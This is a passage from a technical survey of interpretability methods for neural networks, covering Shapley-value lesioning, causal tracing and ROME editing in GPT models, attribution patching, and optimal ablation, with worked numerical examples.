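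Suppose a network of three units succeeds, with a score of 1, only if unit 1 and at least one of units 2 and 3 are intact. Removing unit 1 makes it fail, while removing unit 2 or unit 3 alone changes nothing, so single lesions give 1, 0, 0. For the Shapley values, we can list the six orders of restoring the units and note which unit turns failure into success:

| Order of restoring units | Unit that brings success |
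|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The values for units 1, 2 and 3 are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Lesioning unit 2 or unit 3 alone has no effect because each can compensate for the loss of the other, but deleting both would break the network. This form of overdetermination also occurs in language models.

The Shapley values lose information too. A different network, which succeeds if unit 1 is intact or if units 2 and 3 both are, has the same Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No single unit is necessary in this network, so single lesions give 0, 0, 0. The first network always fails without unit 1, but that unit's Shapley value of 2/3 doesn't show this.

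### Estimating the values from random orderings

Nineteen neurons have 2^19 = 524,288 subsets, and 51 connections have about 2 × 10^15. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their lesioning as exhaustive, which is true of the single lesions, but they sampled the combinations. They drew m = 1,000 random orderings and used the estimate

φ̂(i) = (1/m) · Σ [ v(P(i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i)) ],

where P(i) is the set of units that come before i in an ordering. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. One ordering yields a gain for every unit, so the cost is roughly m·n evaluations instead of 2^n. Here it came to around 70,000 lesioned networks, each of which played 16 games.

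The standard error of the estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's gain across orderings and m is the number of orderings sampled. In the three-unit example, unit 2 gains 1 with probability 1/6 and otherwise 0, so σ is about 0.37 and 1,000 orderings give a standard error of about 0.012. Halving that error would take 4,000 orderings. In a real game, variation in the score between rounds adds to the error. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that larger samples gave consistent values in their network, but they caution that other networks may need more.

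### A loop that matters because of another connection

With joint lesions, neuron 0 ranked as most important, although removing it alone had done no harm. Neuron −4 had a negative value, so on average the score was higher without it. The self-loop on neuron 0 again ranked first among the connections. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, even though cutting it alone changed nothing.

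To see how pairs of connections work together, the researchers treated each pair as one unit, calculated its Shapley value, and subtracted each connection's value when the other is lesioned. A positive remainder means the two contribute more together than separately. The self-loop and the connection from neuron −4 had the largest remainder. These estimates used only 100 orderings, and the researchers acknowledge that their cut-off for ignoring small interactions was arbitrary.

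The recorded activity explained the result. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and its self-loop inhibits it enough for the agent to choose other actions. When the researchers cut the self-loop, neuron 0 became overactive and the agent chose to do nothing far too often. When they also cut the connection from neuron −4, nothing excited neuron 0 and the agent played normally again. This reproduces the Sprague effect in a network with fixed weights, so the effect doesn't require the brain to reorganise itself after damage.

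The mechanism explains the ranks of the two connections better than the rank of neuron 0. Removing that neuron also removes the self-loop and the harmful input, and the remaining network plays just as well as the intact one. The neuron's high Shapley value must therefore come from networks in which other neurons were also missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this value to the self-loop, but they also stress that a Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes, not what it computes.

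### Recorded activity and causal contribution

In a follow-up paper, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers could infer a unit's contribution from its activity, without lesions. They replaced the single score with the network's output over time, so each unit's contribution is also a time series, and the contributions add up to the output at every moment.

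The analysis began with 30 sine waves feeding into one neuron. If the neuron only adds them, each wave's contribution is identical to the wave. If it then doubles the sum, each contribution doubles too. But if it passes the sum through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, each contribution is distorted in a way that depends on the other inputs.

An input's contribution can change even when its activity doesn't. Suppose the output is the tanh of the sum of two inputs. If both inputs equal 1, the output is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, and each input contributes half of it, 0.48. If the second input is −1 instead, the output is zero, but the first input contributes 0.76, because adding it raises the output from 0 to 0.76 when the second input is absent and from −0.76 to 0 when it is present.

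The main experiment trained a recurrent network of 36 units to continue a chaotic signal. Training changed only the weights to the output, while the internal weights stayed random. The activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but the unit contributed considerably to the output. Activity correlated positively with contribution for some units and negatively for others, partly because the output multiplies each activity by a weight, so a tiny fluctuation can have a large effect if its weight is large.

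Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after every lesion to keep the network working. A unit's contribution here is therefore what the other units cannot make up for after retraining. This differs from the quantity measured in the Space Invaders study. They say retraining didn't affect the overall pattern and cite 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Changing the seed doesn't test the effect of retraining, but their supplement includes a run without retraining.

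*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that a neuron with an activation of exactly zero has a Shapley value of zero within its layer if the replacement value is also zero, because the lesion then leaves the activation unchanged. The proof doesn't apply if the replacement value is an average, and a neuron's inactivity can then contribute to the outcome.

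### From 19 neurons to 17,216 filters

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) had already applied the same idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A filter is a unit that responds to the same small pattern anywhere in an image. They lesioned a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and scored each lesioned network by its accuracy on a random batch.

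Plain sampling would have been too slow, so they took two shortcuts. They removed filters in random order, and once accuracy fell below a threshold they considered the network dead and gave the remaining filters a gain of zero. Removing about 10% of the filters was enough to reach that point, so they could skip more than 90% of the evaluations. The other shortcut was to stop sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. For this they needed an error bound. After t samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

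|φ − φ̂| ≤ √(2 · ln(2/δ) · Var / t) + (7R/3) · ln(2/δ) / (t − 1),

where Var is the observed variance of the gains and R the size of their possible range. For unit 2 in the three-unit example, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.1 give a bound of about 0.036, three times the standard error. Ghorbani and Zou also found the bounds pessimistic in practice. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut needed only 8.7% of the usual samples, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from full sampling. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

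Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, twice as many had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance to one class of image, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of that class more than removing those ranked highest by single lesions.

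Negative values were useful for repairing networks. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original test data. Ghorbani and Zou also removed the 16 filters that contributed most to the success of adversarial images, which carry tiny changes designed to fool the network. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on normal images fell to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removed filters could still design a new attack.

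### Attention heads, layers and experts

In language models, researchers have applied the method mostly to larger units. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, estimated how much each of the 144 attention heads in BERT, and each of the 144 in RoBERTa, contributed to the model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They did this for 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped the constructions that relied on similar heads. One group consisted mainly of constructions about words like "ever", which need a negation or a question, and another mainly of restrictions on how questions can be formed. Removing the ten most valuable heads for a construction, 7% of the total, greatly reduced accuracy.

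A network has fewer layers than units, but calculating exact Shapley values for whole layers is still impractical. According to *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 32 layers would require 32 × 2^32 evaluations. Storing and reusing results would reduce this to 2^32, which is still over four billion. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small network to predict how well a model will perform with any given set of layers removed, and calculates Shapley values from those predictions. The accuracy of these values depends on how well the small network predicts performance for untested combinations.

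*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation for the attention heads of TinyLlama and finds that the most important heads are in the middle layers. This approximation leaves out interactions among three or more units, which can cause large errors. In the three-unit example, adding up only the effects of single units and pairs, starting from the fully lesioned network, gives 1, 1/2, 1/2 instead of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6. These values are too high because the calculation counts units 2 and 3 as two separate routes to success without correcting for the overlap.

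*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit and colleagues, 2025) extends the time-series approach to outputs with thousands of values, such as the pixels of a generated image. The method gives each unit a map of contributions with the same dimensions as the output. The paper applies it to image generators and to the language model Mixtral-8x7B.

### An average over mostly damaged networks

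The Shapley value mostly measures a unit's effect in networks that are already missing other units, so it may not explain why the intact network produced an output. In a random ordering of n units, a unit is equally likely to occupy any position, so every possible number of missing units gets the same weight, 1/n. Removing one unit from the intact network therefore gets a weight of 1/3 in the three-unit example, 1/19 for the neurons in the Space Invaders network, and 1/17,216 for Inception-v3. In about half of the comparisons, more than half of the units are already missing. Such a network may also be in a state that no ordinary input could produce.

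Defenders can reply that some damage is necessary, because without it units 2 and 3 in the example would both look useless. They can add that badly damaged networks often have little influence on the ranking. In Inception-v3, about 90% of the comparisons involve networks that no longer work, in which every filter contributes roughly zero. The ranking then comes from networks with up to about 10% of their filters missing. Fekete and Bjerva similarly stop sampling once fewer than half of the heads remain.

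This reply holds only if the score reaches a floor. In Space Invaders, even networks with noise as input or shuffled weights scored between 129 and 175 points, so a heavily lesioned network's score can still rise or fall. The high value of neuron 0 is an example of the effect this can have.

Researchers can also choose the amount of damage directly. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduces COAR, which ablates random subsets containing a fixed fraction of the units and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the set of ablated units. When the fraction is small, every sampled network stays close to the intact one. The scores are not Shapley values, so the argument that only one rule has the four properties doesn't apply to them, and researchers have to justify the fraction they choose.

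The objection is weaker for mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which send each token to only a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. *SHAPE* (2026) notes that these models always run on coalitions of experts, and adapts its Shapley approximation to the coalitions that the model's routing selects. A randomly drawn set of experts could still be one that the model would never choose for that input.

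Researchers can check a ranking from any sampling scheme by removing the top units from the intact network and seeing whether performance drops. Removing Ghorbani and Zou's top filters as a group lowers accuracy measured over many images. Neuron 0 fails the check on its own because the intact Space Invaders network plays as well without it.

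## Locating factual recall in GPT-2 by noise and restoration

The Space Invaders study measured how much a network's overall performance depends on each unit. Researchers can use the same kind of intervention to trace one piece of information, such as a person's gender or a landmark's location, from the prompt to a single predicted word. They did this for gender in GPT-2 in 2020 and for facts in 2022. Other researchers have since questioned what the resulting maps mean.

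### Gender bias in "The nurse said that"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed their method from medical statistics. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

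After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The bias score y is the ratio of the two, about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1, so the total effect of the change was 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 93. To find one neuron's share of this, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when the prompt says "man":

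indirect effect = y("nurse" prompt, neuron's value from "man" prompt) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1.

This is donor-input replacement, averaged here over 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

Replacing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had as much effect as replacing all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network) or the first layer. In tests on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

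The effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap comes from scoring with a ratio. Ten neurons that each double the ratio score 1 apiece, or 10 in total, yet together they multiply it by 1,024. On a single prompt, effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to at most e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54. This is only a rough guide because the published figures are averages over prompts, but it suggests that ratio scoring matters a good deal in GPT-2 small. It matters less in GPT-2 XL, where the same calculation gives 17 and the joint effect was 225.2.

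### Restoring a fact after adding noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to ask where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, recalls facts. Each of their prompts names a subject and stops just before the answer, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

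1. In the actual run, they record every hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds for one token after one layer, and each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP to it.
2. In the noised run, they add random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and the network usually loses the answer.
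3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state with its value from the actual run, then let the network recompute everything that depends on it.

The scores are differences in the probability P of the answer:

total effect = P(actual run) − P(noised run),

indirect effect = P(restored run) − P(noised run).

Repeating this restoration test for every token and layer shows where restoring a single state is enough to bring back part of the answer.

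Meng and colleagues averaged the maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each fact. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoration worked best at two sites. One was at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the network computes its prediction from there. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (The paper's appendix describes the peak at this site as a rise to 15.0%, which would be only 6.5 points.)

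A hidden state's score doesn't identify which of the components below it produced its effect. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the researchers restored the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored single hidden states while holding the MLPs at that token to their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept it. The lower states apparently hold information about the subject that still has to pass through the middle MLPs.

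Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs look up facts about the subject and attention in the upper layers then copies them to the end of the prompt. Some prompts differ from the average, such as one about "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" rather than the last one.

The two sites also appear in other models. Meng and colleagues saw similar maps in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models, though the early peak is weaker in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts the procedure to mixture-of-experts models and measures results by the logit difference between the true answer and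 a false one.

### Editing the layer that tracing picks out

If the middle MLPs store facts, then changing their weights should change what the network recalls. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, that treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a key k representing the subject retrieves a value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the network answer "Paris", then sets

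W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys of ordinary text and Λ is the vector that makes W_new·k equal v*. Among all the changes that achieve this, the formula picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least.

After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made around layer 18, close to the peak from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

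That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many facts, the tracing score peaked well outside the layers that editing methods normally change, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers edited each fact at nine layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a fact should work well at layers where its tracing score is high.

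Tracing scores did little to predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing score to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the tracing score never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the editing task resembled tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the goal.

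They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the network gathers at other layers, so an edit can succeed in a layer that played little part in recalling the original fact. In their view, tracing shows where a representation carries the information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that tracing found the right place. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

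The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring how models store facts, gives three prompts that should all lead to "Paris". Tracing identifies layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are only an illustration, but they show why it is risky to conclude that a fact is stored in a single layer.

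### Changing the noise, the score and the window

The map also depends on how the researcher disturbs the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL using a donor prompt, "The Colosseum is in", instead of adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower is in". The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with donors, depending on how many layers they restored together.

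Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information about the subject, based on the name task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that direct this attention. This recovered the whole logit difference when the name had been swapped (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 when noise had been added. The noise had apparently disrupted the copying heads in ways that their usual inputs couldn't repair. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

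The importance of the last subject token also depends on the score. The table shows the ratio of the summed effects at that token to the summed effects at the subject's middle tokens, for GPT-2 XL with windows of five MLP layers.

| Disturbance | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect of restoration by probability. This combination makes the last token look more important than the middle ones. With the same noise but logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens have the larger effect.

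Restoring several layers at once also sharpens the peak. If the layers' effects added up, restoring a window would recover as much as the sum of restoring each of its layers alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peaks for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum, while restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Restoring a window may keep noise from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may perform a step together that none can perform alone. In either case, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

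Zhang and Nanda recommend using donor prompts wherever a suitable donor exists, and testing single layers before windows of layers. They also suggest disturbing different tokens in turn. In the name task, adding noise to the second "John" or swapping it failed to reveal most of the three heads that copy the right name, but disturbing the two earlier names revealed all three under almost every method.

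### Estimating every unit's effect from one gradient

Patching every neuron of a large model one at a time would take far too many runs. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in 2022 known as attribution patching. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score m changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every unit at once. The estimated effect of replacing unit n with its value from a donor input is

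Î(n) = (n(donor) − n(actual)) · ∂m/∂n,

with the gradient taken in the actual run. One run on each input and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit. Unlike causal tracing, this version approximates a removal test.

The formula is exact when the score depends linearly on the unit. In the two-unit network y = h1 + 2·h2, the donor changed h2 from 1 to −1, so the estimate is (−1 − 1) · 2 = −4, which matches the true drop from 5 to 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in real transformers where the estimate can be far too small, causing a search to miss important units.

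The first error arises in attention, where a head passes scores through a softmax to give each token a share of its attention. The softmax is almost flat when one token has nearly all the attention. Suppose a token's share is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = 8 in the actual run and s = 0 in the donor run. Changing s from 8 to 0 lowers the share from 0.9997 to 0.5. The gradient at s = 8 is only 0.00034, so the estimated fall is 8 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.0027, which is almost two hundred times too small.

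The other cause is cancellation. Suppose replacing a unit changes the score by +5.0 along a direct path and by −4.8 through a later layer, so the true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second change by 4%, the estimated effect is 5.0 − 4.992 = 0.008, and the unit drops far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues correct both problems in a variant called AtP* (with an asterisk). For the parts of a head that determine its attention, the queries and keys, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. This costs less than two extra runs. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each of the L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combine the results:

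ĉ(n) = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |Î(n) with layer l blocked|.

With 36 layers, blocking the layer that carries the −4.8 gives an estimate of 5.0, and blocking the unit's own layer gives zero. Blocking any of the other 34 layers leaves the estimate at 0.008. The combined score is 5.272/35 ≈ 0.15, close to the true 0.2. In practice, researchers average these scores over many pairs of inputs.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the most important units with less computation than any other approximation they tested, and that their corrections improved it further. They use the estimates only to shortlist units, then run the actual patch on each one to discard false positives. To check for units the shortlist missed, they patch random groups of the remaining units and calculate a statistical limit on the size of any missed effects. This limits the error from the approximation, but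 patching itself can still miss a unit if other units compensate when it changes.

### Ranking neurons by ablation and by correlation

Recent work has moved from layers and heads to single neurons, and has compared rankings from interventions with rankings from recorded activity. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. The models only had to copy the answer from the prompt, so this isn't factual recall in Meng and colleagues' sense. A "neuron" in this study is one number in the output of an attention head.

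The researchers selected between one and nine heads in each model using ablation and several control tests, then ranked the neurons inside them in two ways. For the causal ranking, they set each neuron to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For the correlational ranking, they used information gain, which is how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt contains a retrieval question or unrelated arithmetic. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models.

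Kadir and colleagues also trained simple detectors to recognise retrieval prompts, either from the top neuron in the causal ranking or from all the selected heads. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random retrieval prompt above a random other prompt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The new data came from a different source, and the researchers did not retrain the detectors for it.

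| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | One neuron, original data | One neuron, new data | Selected heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

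The rankings could not have differed on the head in Qwen3-8B, because only one head had passed the selection. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons often carry overlapping versions of the same signal, which would explain why the chosen neurons differ between methods. They didn't ablate neurons jointly to test this, and they ran the procedure only once per model.

In Qwen3.5-4B, both rankings chose the same neuron, and its detector was perfect on the original data but did little better than guessing on the new data. This failure shows that a neuron's role on one set of prompts is a poor guide to what its activation means on another. The neuron may still have a causal role, because a detector measures whether someone can read information from a neuron.

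## Choosing the replacement value: optimal ablation

Zhang and Nanda got different maps of factual recall when they changed only how they disturbed the prompt. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that researchers have no agreed way to choose a replacement value. They define a unit's importance by how well the network could have done a task without it if everything else in the network had stayed the same. From this definition, they derive a replacement value, which is the constant that gives the best performance on the task.

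### Deleted information and misleading information

Li and Janson argue that the loss caused by an ablation combines two effects. The first is deletion, which removes information the unit carried about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, inserts misleading information through the replacement value. That information can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other units and produce activations that never occurred in training.

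They give the example of a classifier with only two possible inputs, which relies on one unit to tell them apart. On the first input, it gives the first label a probability of 1. If the unit's information were missing, we would expect the network to give each label 0.5, a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from its original prediction. But if a researcher replaces the unit's activation with its value on the second input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

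A replacement value removes all of the unit's information about the input only if it is independent of that input. Zero, the unit's average activation, and its activation on a randomly chosen task input (resampling) all meet this condition. Adding noise to the actual value doesn't, because some of the original information remains. Using the activation from a matched donor input doesn't either, because that input usually shares most of its words with the original.

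### The constant with the smallest loss

Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and M(x | do(h = a)) its output when unit h has the constant value a. Optimal ablation uses

loss(a) = average over task inputs of L( M(x | do(h = a)), M(x) ),

a* = the value of a with the smallest loss(a),

where L is usually the KL divergence. The unit's importance is loss(a*).

The target outcome is the network's own prediction. Li and Janson prefer it to the correct answer partly because a network may trade some accuracy on one task for better performance on others. Part of the network could then be more accurate on that task than the whole network, and a search for the most accurate part would leave out units that affect the actual predictions.

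No replacement value chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than a*. Zero and the mean activation are constants, and a* has the smallest loss of any constant. If the value is drawn at random, as in resampling, the expected loss is an average of loss(a) over the possible draws. None of these losses is below loss(a*), so their average can't be either. The proof doesn't cover replacement values taken from matched donor inputs, because those values depend on x.

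A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Let y be the larger of h1 and h2. On half of the inputs h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and on the other half the values are reversed, so y is always 1. With squared error as the loss, replacing h1 gives these results:

| Replacement for h1 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 |
| Resampled activation | 0.25 |
| Average (0.5) | 0.125 |
| Optimal constant (1) | 0 |

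A constant of 1 carries no information about which kind of input the network received, yet it causes no loss. By Li and Janson's definition, the losses in the other three rows therefore come entirely from spoofing. In a linear network such as y = h1 + 2·h2, the average is already the optimal constant for squared error.

For real networks, Li and Janson fit the constant by gradient descent, starting from the unit's average and repeatedly adjusting it on small batches of inputs to lower the loss. The proof covers only the true optimum, which this procedure can fail to reach.

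*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a direct formula for attention heads. For each number in the head's output, the constant is

c* = (Σ η·h − Σ g) / Σ η,

where the sums run over inputs, h is the actual activation, g is the slope of the loss and η its curvature. The formula comes from treating the loss as a quadratic. It gives more weight to inputs on which the head's exact value matters, and reduces to the average when the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel. In the example above, the curvature is 2 when h1 = 1 and 0 when h1 = 0, and every slope is zero, so c* is 1. If the constant is the same at every token position, a researcher can add its effect to a later bias and delete the head altogether, which makes the model cheaper to run.

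Pochinkov (2024) proposes another constant that needs no fitting, the unit's most common activation.

### How far the rankings agree

Li and Janson compared replacement values on the name task with John and Mary, ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small in turn. For the donor input they used the same sentence with different random names.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median unit) | Rank correlation with donor inputs |
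|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Donor input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, a better constant would avoid two thirds of the loss from mean replacement and almost nine tenths of the loss from zeroing. The choice of replacement value also changes how units rank, and zeroing produces the ranking least similar to the one from donor inputs.

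Li and Janson compare optimal ablation with donor inputs because they consider donor inputs the best earlier way to isolate the effect of deletion. But they argue that optimal ablation may be better, so agreement between the two methods can't show which is right. The optimal and donor losses are close for the median unit, while the average donor loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss, so the two methods must differ greatly on some units.

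### Smaller circuits with lower loss

In a second set of experiments, Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for circuits made of connections. Each of the model's 32,491 connections carries the output of one head or MLP to a later one. To ablate a connection, they sent the later component a constant while other components still received the real activation. Each head or MLP had one constant, which they used at every token position.

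Their search algorithm gives each connection a probability of belonging to the circuit. It samples many circuits, in which some connections carry a random mixture of their actual and replacement values, and uses the resulting gradients to adjust the probabilities. A penalty on the number of connections keeps the circuit small. When the search uses optimal ablation, it fits the replacement constants at the same time.

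On the name task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than donor inputs, 62% lower than mean replacement and 88% lower than resampling. A fitted constant should nearly always give a lower loss than an average or a resampled value, whatever the circuit, so these figures alone don't show that optimal ablation found better circuits.

Comparing these circuits with ones that earlier researchers had worked out by hand is more informative. Li and Janson also used a second task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses 29% below the handmade circuit's on the name task and 42% below on the year task. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% and 70–84% below those of the handmade circuits, respectively.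 Li and Janson infer that the handmade circuits contain roughly the right parts, and that the other methods inflate their losses by inserting misleading values outside the circuit.

The fitted constants might instead make up for parts that a circuit lacks, which would also narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits. Li and Janson checked for this with random circuits of 400 to 500 connections on the name task. After brief fitting, these had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by the search. So fitted constants can't make an arbitrary circuit work. They did reduce the random circuits' loss by 40% relative to mean replacement, but the loss doesn't show whether they did so by removing misleading information or by making up for missing parts.

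*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Switching to jointly fitted constants brought some circuits closer to the full model on a task involving Python docstrings (short descriptions inside program code), but large disagreements remained on the name task. Better constants therefore don't guarantee that a circuit explains why the network was wrong.

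### Factual recall with a fitted constant

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. They fitted the constant on 60% of the facts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in the actual run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored layers and measured what share of the lost probability returned.

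The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6%, while the highest score for any window of five attention layers under noise was 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15–23 averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% with the constant.

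The fitting may account for part of the higher peak, because Li and Janson chose the constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible. But it can't easily explain why the scores for other layers fell.

The results also weaken Meng and colleagues' claim that the MLPs at the last subject token play a special role. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token recovered up to 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%. Zhang and Nanda had found a similar shift towards earlier subject tokens when they kept the noise but scored by logit difference.

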